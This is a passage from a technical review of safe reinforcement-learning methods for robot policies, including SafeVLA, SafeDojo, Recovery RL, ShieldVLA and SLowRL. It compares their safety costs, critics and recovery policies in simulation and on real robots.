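Reward-only fine-tuning most likely produced a more persistent robot. FLaRe's reward function doesn't reward giving up or penalize hitting a wall, so a policy that can't find its target loses nothing by continuing to try. This is a real loss of safety, even if SPOC's lower safety cost came partly from inactivity. Separating the effect of less careful movement from that of greater activity would require counting violations per meter traveled or per attempted grasp, and no such figures exist for these policies. The same uncertainty applies to SafeVLA, which often stopped moving on the impossible tasks after exploring for a while. Stopping is a sensible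 response, but it accounts for some of SafeVLA's low safety cost.

### Fixed penalties, cost limits and training scenes

A simpler approach subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward each time the robot violates a constraint. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a variant of FLaRe called FLaRe-RS, for "reward shaping". On Safety-ObjNav, it brought the cost below 5, down from FLaRe's 12.36 but still well above SafeVLA's 1.85. They also tried a range of fixed penalties, but none that met the cost limit reached SafeVLA's success rate.

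Hu, Hendrix and colleagues got better results with a fixed penalty. They subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each collision and trained FLaRe for six more hours on the original fetching task, which doesn't have Safety-CHORES's hazard checks. Collisions fell from 10.0 to 3.1 per episode, while the success rate only fell from 66.9% to 66.7%. So a fixed penalty can reduce collisions with almost no loss of success if its size happens to suit the task. With the multiplier, an engineer instead chooses how much unsafe behavior is acceptable, and training finds the penalty.

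Someone still has to set the limit on safety cost. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of FLaRe's converged cost, which was 11.5982 on Safety-ObjNav. They say this is common practice and avoids arbitrary absolute values. But it ties the limit to another policy's safety record rather than to any level of harm. If FLaRe's cost had been twice as high, SafeVLA's limit would have doubled too. Stricter limits lowered the cost in their tests, though a limit of 10% might reduce the success rate slightly. A company putting this robot in a kitchen would need a limit based on the harm a violation does to people and property.

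The scenes used in training also matter. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the Lagrangian method but trained in simple one-room scenes without the hazards. The cost on Safety-ObjNav rose from 1.85 to 5.01, which was even higher than with FLaRe-RS, because the policy had no fragile objects to learn to avoid. The success rate fell from 0.865 to 0.645, so training in simple rooms also made navigation worse. Training in houses with several rooms but no hazards would have shown how much of the increase in cost came from the missing hazards alone.

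The method is less sensitive to the exact rule for updating the multiplier. PID-Lagrangian, a variant that also reacts to how fast the cost is changing, had a cost of 1.64 on Safety-ObjNav, within the limit of 2.32. Augmented-Lagrangian, another variant, had a cost of 3.33, which is over the limit but still far below FLaRe's.

### Changed surroundings and a real robot

If the robot moves to a new home, the walls and furniture will look different. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by changing colors, lighting and materials, without training the policy any further.

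| Change to the scene | ObjNav: success | ObjNav: cost | PickUp: success | PickUp: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.865 | 1.85 | 0.928 | 0.37 | 0.637 | 8.98 |
| Colors | 0.804 | 3.10 | 0.902 | 1.82 | 0.602 | 15.34 |
| Lighting | 0.833 | 2.49 | 0.928 | 0.69 | 0.605 | 8.52 |
| Materials | 0.839 | 2.98 | 0.916 | 0.64 | 0.653 | 8.24 |
| All three | 0.817 | 3.21 | 0.903 | 0.41 | 0.589 | 12.50 |

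Success rates held up well, and safety costs stayed far below FLaRe's in unchanged scenes. But on Safety-ObjNav, all four changes pushed the cost above 2.32, the limit the policy was trained to satisfy. New colors alone raised the cost of fetching by about 70%, to more than SPOC's in unchanged scenes.

The cost for unchanged Fetch scenes is 8.98 in these results but 8.08 in the main comparison, so one figure is presumably a misprint. The reduction relative to FLaRe is similar either way, at 79% or 81%. But the discrepancy may affect whether SafeVLA met its own limit, since 20% of FLaRe's measured cost would be about 8.7, which is between the two figures.

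SafeVLA's costs also stayed low under other changes. With garbled instructions, the success rate on Safety-ObjNav fell to 0.296, but the cost rose only to 2.55. In a separate collection of scenes, including hospitals and shops, the average cost was 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe and 14.4 for SPOC. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to review records of unsafe behavior and propose hazards that had not been used in training. Violations of five of these, including getting stuck in doorways and making objects fall, totaled 0.53 per episode for SafeVLA and 11.14 for FLaRe. This is weaker evidence of generalization than it seems, because the original five hazards already covered at least 95% of the events counted under the new ones.

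All of these numbers come from simulation. Zhang and colleagues also tested a policy on a physical robot with two Realman arms and dexterous hands, using a pick-up task. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in the simulator, and they have posted videos, but they do not give the number of trials, the success rate or the collision rate. Unlike in the main experiments, other software converted the camera images into object positions for the policy, and the team adjusted the simulator's physics to match the robot. It remains unclear whether SafeVLA's constraints hold outside the simulator.

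### Rare episodes with many violations

SafeVLA limits only the average cost, so a rare episode can still have very many violations. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, therefore count a policy as safe only if the average cost over its worst 10% of episodes is within the limit. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) applies this kind of limit during training.

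To address this problem, Zhang and colleagues examine the distribution of costs over their test episodes. They report that no SafeVLA episode had a cost above 10 and that its worst episode had one thirty-fifth the cost of FLaRe's worst, a large reduction for a method that constrains only the average. But the limit of 10 can hardly apply to Safety-Fetch, where the average cost was 8.08, because nearly every episode would have to contain many violations. With new colors, the average alone was over 15. The test also used at most 200 episodes per task, so it could have missed very rare disasters.

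These are also counts of violations, so they don't show whether any single violation was severe. Knocking over a gas canister adds 1 to the total cost, however hard the robot hits it. Zhang and colleagues list severity-weighted costs and limits on the worst cases as future work.

A policy can also have a low average while committing small violations often. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) counted only successes without any violation. By that measure, SafeVLA scored 0.59 on navigation and 0.34 on fetching, far below its ordinary success rates. Hu and colleagues, who developed the VLSA filter, object that this kind of training makes safety a soft goal, with nothing to stop an unsafe action once the robot is running. An engineer could add a filter such as theirs to a policy trained this way.

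### Learning the cost from predicted video

SafeVLA needs a simulator that tracks where every object is and what the robot has touched. The simulated robot also has to crash repeatedly for the policy to learn. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces most of this simulation with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the cameras would show if the robot carried out a given sequence of actions.

The world model is a general video generator, Wan 2.2, fine-tuned on 1,500 recorded simulator episodes for each group of tasks. Half of those episodes contain collisions. Training then proceeds as follows:

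1. From one starting image and instruction, the VLA produces 16 different attempts at the task, in chunks of eight actions.
2. The world model predicts the video for each attempt, one chunk at a time.
3. A classifier estimates from each predicted frame whether the robot has completed the task. The average is the reward.
4. A small network, the safety head, estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. It uses the world model's internal representation of the current scene and the next eight actions.
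5. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.
6. Training makes attempts with above-average reward more likely and those with above-average cost less likely, with a Lagrange multiplier as the weight on cost.

Averaging only the 16 riskiest steps keeps a long, uneventful motion from hiding a short collision. Suppose an attempt lasts 240 steps and has a 90% contact probability in 16 of them and none in the rest. The average contact probability over all steps is 0.06, but the cost in *SafeDojo* is 0.9. A very brief contact can still stay within the limit of 0.2, since three steps of certain contact and no other risk give a cost of $3/16\approx0.19$.

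The method updates its multiplier with the same kind of rule as SafeVLA, using a step size of 0.05. Because the cost is a probability, each update changes the multiplier very little. At an average cost of 0.3, for example, it goes from 0.200 to 0.205. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, so the starting value matters greatly. On one task, the rate of safe success (completing the task without a collision) was 38%, 58% and 26% for starting values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. In a separate comparison on that task, an adaptive multiplier achieved 48% and a fixed one 46%. At these settings, the method is close to a fixed penalty that someone has to tune.

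### How SafeDojo compares with SafeVLA

The experiments used the SafeLIBERO tasks, with the obstacle either close to the target object (Level I) or in the robot's path (Level II). All methods started from the same OpenVLA-OFT policy, which had been fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. No method trained on Level II. The collision rates below are averages of the published figures for the 16 tasks.

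| | Level I: collisions | Level I: safe success | Level II: collisions | Level II: safe success | Real robot: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 36.1% | 39.0% | 29.4% | 43.4% | 10% |
| Reward-only PPO | 38.6% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 43.3% | 14% |
| VLSA's filter | 18.5% | 28.5% | 11.5% | 30.5% | 16% |
| SafeVLA | 28.8% | 45.0% | 24.1% | 49.5% | 36% |
| SafeDojo | 27.3% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 49.6% | 70% |

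The initial policy collided in more than a third of Level I episodes even though, like π0 and Octo in the experiments by Tölle and colleagues, it had seen only safe demonstrations. Reward-only fine-tuning barely changed the collision rate, in contrast to FLaRe's result on Safety-Fetch. It also barely changed the policy's overall behavior, since task success on Level I rose by only two percentage points. How much reward-only training harms safety probably depends on how much it changes the policy.

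In simulation, SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA comes from completing more tasks. SafeDojo collided about as often as SafeVLA on Level I and slightly more often on Level II, where their safe success differed by one episode out of 800. The filter prevented by far the most collisions but reduced task success on Level I from 52% to 32%. In VLSA's tests with π0.5, it had raised task success.

The comparison also favors SafeDojo because it is easier to train a policy for one task than for several. SafeDojo trained a separate policy for each task, while SafeVLA appears to have had one policy for each group of four.

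SafeDojo's lead is much larger on a real Franka arm. Each method had ten trials on each of five tasks, such as putting bread into a toaster, with a box in the way. SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 trials without touching the box, and SafeVLA completed 18. WoVR, which also trains in a world model but has no safety cost, completed 33 trials but touched the box in 22 of them. This is good evidence that what the robot learned from the predicted costs transferred to the real arm. *SafeDojo* describes the number of trials as modest, and the obstacle was always a box on the robot's usual path.

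SafeDojo adapted to each real task with 50 collision-free demonstrations and no recordings of real accidents. All its collision data came from the 750 unsafe simulator episodes per group of tasks, whereas training SafeVLA on one group produced 4,282. Needing fewer unsafe episodes would matter most for tasks that are hard to simulate, but SafeDojo has not yet been shown to work without a simulator.

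Its cost estimates can also be wrong. On held-out data, the safety head ranked a step with contact above one without contact 91% to 97% of the time. But policy training favors unsafe actions that the safety head scores as safe, and errors in the predicted video accumulate over a long task. On the first task in the benchmark, the chosen policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2, yet it collided in 28% of its episodes in the simulator.

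## Safety critics reused or retrained during adaptation

The safety head in *SafeDojo* is a safety critic, a learned function that estimates whether an action in a given state will lead to a violation. Developers can use a critic to block actions, to hand control to a backup policy, or to guide training. A critic learns from the situations one policy encountered, and fine-tuning that policy changes which situations the robot encounters. For example, a robot that learns to run faster reaches speeds and postures that may be missing from the critic's training data, so the critic's estimates for them can be wrong.

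### A critic carried over to a harder task

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic together with a policy on an easy task and reused it on a harder one. Their method, SQRL, does the first stage where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator. The critic learns to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big],$$

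where $I(s)$ is 1 if the state is a failure, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Since a failure ends the episode, $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is the probability of a future failure, discounted by how far away it is.

During fine-tuning, the policy samples several possible actions. The algorithm discards those with a score above a threshold $\epsilon$ and picks one of the rest, favoring actions that the policy considers likely. If none passes, the robot takes the action with the lowest score. Leaving out a constant, the policy is meanwhile trained to maximize

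$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{\text{target}}(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+\nu\big(\epsilon-Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the reward for the new task, and the second encourages varied actions. The third, with the Lagrange multiplier $\nu$, trains the policy to propose actions that the critic scores as safe.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks:

- In a navigation task with noisy movements, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer detour. It fell in about 1% of the time during fine-tuning.
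- A Minitaur quadruped learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then had to reach 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time. With SAC, the same learning algorithm without a critic, it fell about three times as often.
- A five-fingered hand learned to rotate a cube by 90 degrees and then by 135. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods compared, but plain SAC was better at rotating it.

The Minitaur trained for 500,000 steps in episodes of at most 500 steps, so it ran at least 1,000 episodes. If it fell in 5% of them, it fell at least 50 times, which is harmless in simulation but a lot for a real robot.

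Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the risk stays below the threshold throughout fine-tuning if the critic is exact, every safe state has a safe action, and the pretraining data cover every state and action that occurs during fine-tuning. A new task can easily break the last assumption. The published procedure leaves the critic unchanged during fine-tuning, so the critic's errors would remain.

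The default settings also limit how far ahead the critic can flag a fall. With a discount factor of 0.7, a fall that is certain to happen in six steps scores $0.7^6\approx0.12$, which is above the threshold of 0.1. If the fall is seven steps away, the score is 0.08 and the action passes. This is safe only if the robot can still prevent the fall with six steps left.

The experiments show that reusing a pretrained safety critic can make learning a new task safer, but not whether the Minitaur could still walk safely at 0.3 m/s afterwards. They therefore don't establish whether SQRL prevents forgetting.

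### Handing control to a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses the same kind of critic but keeps updating it while the robot learns. When the critic gives the task policy's proposed action too high a risk score, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers the robot back to safer states, so the task policy's training can focus on reward.

The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recordings of deliberate violations. In a simulated task where a gripper had to pull out one block without toppling the others, 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps contained a violation. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers skipped this pretraining, but it dropped much less when they kept the pretraining and switched off the later updates. This seems to favor reusing a critic without retraining it, although the recordings came from the same environment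 as the later task, so the critic had little to relearn.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also tested the method on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate cable-driven arms. Using images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. Over three training runs, the method's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method.

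In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control during at least 95% of the remaining violations, so the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the remaining violations. The critic missed the danger every time, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to policies already trained on demonstrations. Its critic is a world model that predicts the next few steps and estimates the risk of a failure that a person would have to fix, such as a broken glass. Both the critic and the recovery policy stay fixed during fine-tuning. The researchers did not retrain the recovery policy because they had little failure data, and they found that keeping it fixed made exploration safer.

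On three tasks with a real Franka arm, including pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall, the method reduced these failures by 73.1% on average and improved performance by 11.3%. The researchers had recorded failures for the same skills they fine-tuned, so the results are evidence that a fixed critic can work well when the hazards stay the same, but weaker evidence about new hazards.

### The worst margin ahead

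ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi's method for fine-tuning VLAs, uses a critic based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory for finding the states from which a robot can stay safe. This critic estimates how close the robot will come to a limit or how far it will go past it, whereas SQRL's critic estimates how likely a failure is.

Let $\ell(s)=-g(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, such as the clearance above a table, which is negative during a violation. The reachability value is

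$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge0}\ \ell(s_t),$$

the worst margin from now on if the robot acts as safely as it can. A negative value means that a violation is unavoidable.

Suppose a gripper is 6 cm above its limit and moving down. At each step, it can reduce its speed by 1 cm per step. If it brakes as hard as possible, its margins develop as follows:

| Current speed | Margins from now on | Value |
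|---|---|---|
| 3 cm per step | 6, 4, 3, 3 cm | 3 cm |
| 4 cm per step | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 5 cm per step | 6, 2, −1, −3, −4, −4 cm | −4 cm |

The current margin is 6 cm in every row, but at 5 cm per step the gripper can no longer stop in time.

The value can be worked out backward from the end, because each state's value is either its own margin or the best value available at the next step, whichever is smaller. For the gripper at 4 cm per step, the final margin of 0 gives $\min(1,0)=0$ for the state before it, then $\min(3,0)=0$ and $\min(6,0)=0$. ShieldVLA's critic learns a discounted version of this rule, the safety Bellman equation:

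$$Q^s(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q^s(s',a')\big]\Big\}.$$

Discounting ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution, but it makes the scores too high. Suppose the margin is 6 cm now and the best value at the next step is −0.2 cm. With $\gamma=0.95$, the score is $0.05\times6-0.95\times0.2=0.11$, so the action looks safe even though a violation is certain. With $\gamma=0.99$, the score is −0.14, which correctly marks the action as unsafe. Tayal and Nambi used 0.95 in one environment and 0.99 in the other four.

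Some of the experiments also omit the maximum over next actions. In the two household tasks, the critic uses the best of the robot's 20 possible actions. In the other three environments, it uses the action that the current policy would take, so the score describes how safe that policy will be and becomes outdated as fine-tuning changes the policy.

### Training on reward or on safety

ShieldVLA uses the critic as a gate during training. For each observation $o$, the critic scores the policy's average action $\bar a_\theta(o)$. If the score is above a small threshold $\delta$, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, it ignores the reward and only tries to raise the safety score:

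$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}-\beta\,(1-\zeta)\,Q^s(o,\bar a_\theta(o))\big],$$

where $\zeta$ is 1 if the action passes and 0 if it doesn't. For a robot crossing an open floor, training considers only progress toward the goal. If the robot is heading into a tight corner, training shifts its action in whatever direction the critic scores as safer.

SafeVLA's multiplier weighs cost against reward in every state. ShieldVLA keeps a similar multiplier, $\beta$, which rises when the average cost exceeds a budget, but $\beta$ has no effect in states where the action passes the safety check.

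The critic trains alongside the policy to keep up with its changing behavior. Each round of fine-tuning adds the robot's latest experience to a memory, and the critic trains on samples from it before the policy changes again. The memory also keeps old violations, which are rare and would otherwise be quickly lost. Tayal and Nambi argue that a critic frozen at the start would become inaccurate, but they don't report testing one. The closest evidence is the modest benefit of online updates in *Recovery RL*.

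After training, the robot runs the VLA without a critic or filter. This avoids the delays of the language-conditioned filter, but nothing blocks an unsafe action if the VLA outputs one.

The convergence proof doesn't guarantee safety because it applies only to exact calculations, while the critic is a neural network trained on limited data. If the critic overestimates the safety of a dangerous state, the policy is trained to seek reward there. Tayal and Nambi therefore call all their safety claims empirical.

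### Results in five simulated environments

All five tests ran in simulation, including those with models of real robots. In Dubins-VL, a car moving at a fixed speed steers around circular obstacles. In TurtleBot-Nav, a wheeled robot drives to a colored ball, and in Franka-Reach, an arm reaches a target without touching a cylinder. The other two tests are the navigation and fetching tasks from SafeVLA's benchmark. An episode counts as a success only if it has no safety violations.

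| Environment | Success: no safety method | Success: SafeVLA | Success: ShieldVLA | Cost: no safety method | Cost: SafeVLA | Cost: ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 45.7 | 2.66 | 1.3 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 22.2 | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 13.2 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 14.1 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
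| Franka-Reach | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 45.0 | 13.4 | 3.50 |

ShieldVLA had a higher success rate and a lower cost than SafeVLA in every environment. Its success rate averaged 0.13 higher. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the costs in the table give 47%. The 57% figure is correct only if ShieldVLA's cost on Dubins-VL was zero, as one passage of the paper states, rather than the 1.3 shown in the table.

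ShieldVLA's advantage was smallest in household navigation, where it reduced the cost by 21%. A method based on control barrier functions had an even lower cost there, 1.22, but succeeded in only 24% of episodes. In three of the five environments, more than half of ShieldVLA's episodes failed or included a violation.

As with SafeVLA, the high costs without a safety method mean that these results are about teaching a constraint, not preserving one.

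### What the critic and the gate contributed

To test the gate, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic but used its score as a penalty in every state. On TurtleBot-Nav, this version had a cost of 7.80 and a success rate of 0.33, compared with 6.90 and 0.54 with the gate. SafeVLA's cost was 14.6, so most of the cost reduction occurred without the gate. The gate mainly improved the success rate.

Results also depend on the threshold $\delta$. On Dubins-VL, increasing it from 0 to 0.05 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.82 and raised the success rate from 0.42 to 0.46. At 0.15, the cost was 0.08 and the success rate 0.41. The threshold needs tuning for each environment, and the five experiments used values from 0.05 to 0.2.

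Tayal and Nambi also changed the colors and lighting of the scenes after training. In household navigation, ShieldVLA's safety cost fell from 1.44 to between 0.77 and 1.17, while SafeVLA's rose. When both colors and lighting changed, ShieldVLA's cost rose to 10.7 on TurtleBot-Nav and 7.18 in fetching. They suggest that ShieldVLA is robust because the critic becomes more cautious in unfamiliar scenes and triggers the gate earlier. That doesn't fit the method as described, because the gate works only during training.

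### Danger scores from a vision-language model

The safety Bellman equation needs a margin for every state. A simulator can measure the distance to an obstacle, but a camera image doesn't contain such a number. ShieldVLA therefore asks a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to rate each image:

1. The model answers five questions with scores between 0 and 1, for example how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to maneuver.
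2. The software multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a total severity $\rho$.
3. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, converts the severity into a margin $\hat\ell=-(a\rho+b)$. It sets $a$ and $b$ using one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

The labels are easy to produce but imprecise. If a robot drives safely for 90 steps and then hits a chair, all the images from that episode count as unsafe.

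The resulting scores are only slightly better than chance. In household navigation, the model rated an image from an unsafe episode as more severe than one from a safe episode about 55% of the time. It ranked difficult TurtleBot-Nav images, taken shortly before contact, correctly 51% of the time, or 61% after a larger model had suggested two more questions.

A smaller version of the model did no better than chance on the difficult images with the original questions, often giving the same answer to all five questions. Yet a policy trained with its scores had a success rate of 0.56 and a cost of 7.59, close to the 0.54 and 6.90 with the larger model. So it is unclear how much ShieldVLA's improvement depends on accurate danger scores.

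Another experiment replaced the scores with a plain signal for whether the robot had collided.

| Environment | Success: danger scores | Success: collision signal | Cost: danger scores | Cost: collision signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | 0.54 | 0.31 | 6.90 | 2.80 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 0.49 | 0.60 | 5.50 | 7.14 |
| Franka-Reach | 0.45 | 0.25 | 3.50 | 1.20 |

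Tayal and Nambi write that the collision signal ruined task performance in three of the four environments, but their results show a large drop in only two. In those two, the collision signal also reduced the safety cost by more than half. They explain that the signal contains no information about danger until contact, so the gate closes too early and the policy becomes too cautious. In these two environments, the robot therefore performed its tasks better with the danger scores than with the collision signal, but less safely.

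### Scores that do not rise before a collision

A danger score would be most useful if it warned before contact. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested this in simulated driving with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. They compared each image with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The policy received a bonus when the image matched a description of safe driving, and the Lagrange multiplier increased when it matched a description of danger.

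They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the budget.

| Environment | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet Safety-Gym | 13.2% | 12.7% |

CLIP's scores appear to have helped in the hardest traffic and hurt in the easiest, though the easy result comes from only three training runs per method. Part of the improvement in the hardest traffic may come from cars that barely drove. There, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost but almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

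In a separate racing simulator, Tetteh and Fleming checked whether the scores changed in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision. A useful warning score would be higher before a collision more than half the time. All 96 measurements were below half, so the scores tended to be lower shortly before a collision. They did not run this test in MetaDrive, so they cannot say what caused the improvement there.

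This method's multiplier uses the average score over 20,000 steps, which hides when a warning occurred, so even a perfect warning would not have helped. In practice, the scores changed the multiplier by less than 0.0004.

ShieldVLA doesn't have this problem, because its critic uses each image's score. The safety Bellman equation also passes a low margin back to the steps that led to it, so the critic can learn to predict a collision even if the vision-language model recognizes it only when it happens. But the model must still recognize the collision at that point, and even the best model in Tabbara and colleagues' labeling test missed many unsafe images. A contact sensor, where available, detects collisions more reliably. Danger scores are more useful for harms that no sensor measures, such as a spill.

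### Critics in unfamiliar states and on new robots

One way to deal with a critic's errors is to train several critics and combine their predictions into a cautious estimate based on the most pessimistic ones. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) did this for simulated quadrupeds in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. Each critic predicts whether the robot will avoid a failure over the next several steps. The robots had fewer catastrophic failures when pushed or placed on different terrain. Like SPiDR's penalty, the method can't catch a mistake that all the models share.

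Reusing a safety critic on a new robot body is harder because many VLAs only specify how the gripper should move, and the same gripper movement can swing one robot's elbow clear of a shelf and another's into it. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) therefore gave a reachability critic the position and velocity of every arm segment. They trained it on four simulated two-armed robots and tested it on a fifth, leaving out each of the five in turn. The safety filter using this critic reduced collisions on the unfamiliar robot without further training, and training on four robots worked better than training on one.

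*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) similarly distinguishes general rules from physical limits. A rule such as treating fragile objects carefully may carry over to a new robot, but distances have to be worked out again for its geometry, tools and sensors.

Retraining a critic on the new robot requires someone to produce examples of violations. For the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of them with violations, by steering the instrument toward the nearest obstacle. This method is acceptable with 3D-printed obstacles but not with people. ShieldVLA would need similar work before it could run on hardware. Tayal and Nambi expect to recalibrate its danger scores on images from the real robot and readjust the threshold $\delta$.

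## Low-rank fine-tuning of a quadruped robot

Fine-tuning a legged robot on real hardware is risky, because a fall can break the robot and a policy may get worse before it gets better. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) combine a recovery policy, which takes over when the robot is about to exceed a safety limit, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how fine-tuning can change the original policy. They tested the method on a Unitree Go2 quadruped with policies for trotting and jumping.

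They had trained both policies in a simulator, using a design from Omar and Khadiv's *Learning to Act Through Contact* (2025). The policy receives a plan of where and when each foot should touch the ground, and learns to carry it out through reinforcement learning.

### What a low-rank correction can change

Each layer of the network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W_0$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds a correction:

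$$h = W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{\rho}\,BAx .$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times \rho$ and $A$ is $\rho \times k$, where $\rho$ is the rank. The scale $\alpha$ is fixed, and fine-tuning adjusts only $A$ and $B$.

A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights in $W_0$. At rank 1, $A$ and $B$ have 256 entries each, so fine-tuning adjusts 512 numbers, about 0.8% as many as in $W_0$. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the correction is zero at first and the robot starts with exactly the behavior it learned in simulation.

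A rank-1 correction uses $A$ to reduce a layer's input to a single number, multiplies a fixed vector $B$ by that number, and adds the scaled result to the layer's output. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with a scale of 1, $A=(1,-1)$ and $B=(0.1,\,0.2)$. The input (3, 1) gives $3-1=2$, so the correction adds (0.2, 0.4) to the output. The input (1, 1) gives 0, which leaves the output unchanged. This correction always changes the second output by twice as much as the first, whereas full fine-tuning could change the two independently.

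However, the rank doesn't limit the size of the correction. If $B$ grows to (10, 20), the correction for the first input is (20, 40), but the correction matrix still has rank 1. A correction that large could make the robot fall even though every original weight is intact. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) therefore introduces a version of LoRA with an explicit upper limit on the correction's size, which SLowRL doesn't have.

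*Efficient Morphology-Aware Policy Transfer to New Embodiments* (2025) included LoRA among its methods for moving a policy to new robot bodies. It predates the work of Daneshmand and colleagues, who knew of no earlier use of parameter-efficient fine-tuning for high-frequency robot control.

### When the recovery policy takes over

At every time step, a filter checks the robot's state. If the filter predicts a violation, such as too much roll or pitch, the recovery policy's action replaces the main policy's. The recovery policy returns the robot to a stable upright posture at low speed.

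The researchers trained the recovery policy in simulation with varied masses, friction and external forces. Episodes started from many states, and a large penalty discouraged the policy from letting the robot fail. The same recovery policy serves both trotting and jumping.

*Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021) used a recovery policy to get the robot back on its feet after a fall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used one to prevent falls while a real quadruped was learning. *Agile But Safe* (2024) used one as a backup for a fast-running quadruped.

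Yang and colleagues give the limits for their robot, a Unitree A1. The recovery policy took over if the body was lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm, tilted by more than about 15 degrees, moved sideways faster than 0.5 m/s, or rolled faster than about 29 degrees per second. These limits would not suit a jump, which takes the body above 30 cm on purpose. Daneshmand and colleagues don't give the limits they used.

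Strict limits can prevent the robot from learning. Yang and colleagues tested this in simulation with a "catwalk", in which the robot walks with its left and right feet close together. Halving the limits on sideways and rolling speed reduced falls from 335 to 275, a difference within the variation between runs. The recovery policy acted more than twice as often, and the reward dropped from 1,575 to 677.

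The rule for returning control also affected how often the robot fell in that study. The main policy got control back only if a simple physics model predicted that the robot would stay within the limits for a certain time. The simulated robot fell 551 times without this prediction and 204 times with a prediction covering 0.32 seconds.

### Failures during fine-tuning

Daneshmand and colleagues counted falls, collisions and joint-limit violations during fine-tuning. The figures below are averages over four runs with different random seeds.

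| Method | Trot: failures per run | Jump: failures per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| LoRA without recovery policy | Not tested | Not tested |
| LoRA with recovery policy (SLowRL) | 0.0 | 2.0 |

These numbers come from the table in *SLowRL*. For jumping, the paper's text instead reports 27 failures for full fine-tuning with the recovery policy and none for SLowRL.

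The failure counts in the table almost certainly come from simulation, although the setting isn't stated. The only hardware results are for jumping, and they include full fine-tuning only with the recovery policy. The table also covers trotting and full fine-tuning without protection. An average of 69 failures per run over four runs would also mean 276 failures on a real robot. In the simulated tests, the researchers moved the policies from Isaac, the simulator used for pretraining, to MuJoCo, which calculates contact forces differently.

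The original policy was deliberately fragile in these tests, so a sturdier one might have failed less often under every method. The methods can still be compared because they all started from the same policy. With the recovery policy active, full fine-tuning led to 7.5 failures per trotting run and SLowRL to none. The original policy could therefore probably trot in MuJoCo without failing, at least with the recovery policy's help, and full fine-tuning made it worse.

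This is some evidence that the policy lost a constraint during adaptation. It would be stronger if the researchers had also counted failures by the original policy without fine-tuning. They ran that policy in MuJoCo but report only its reward.

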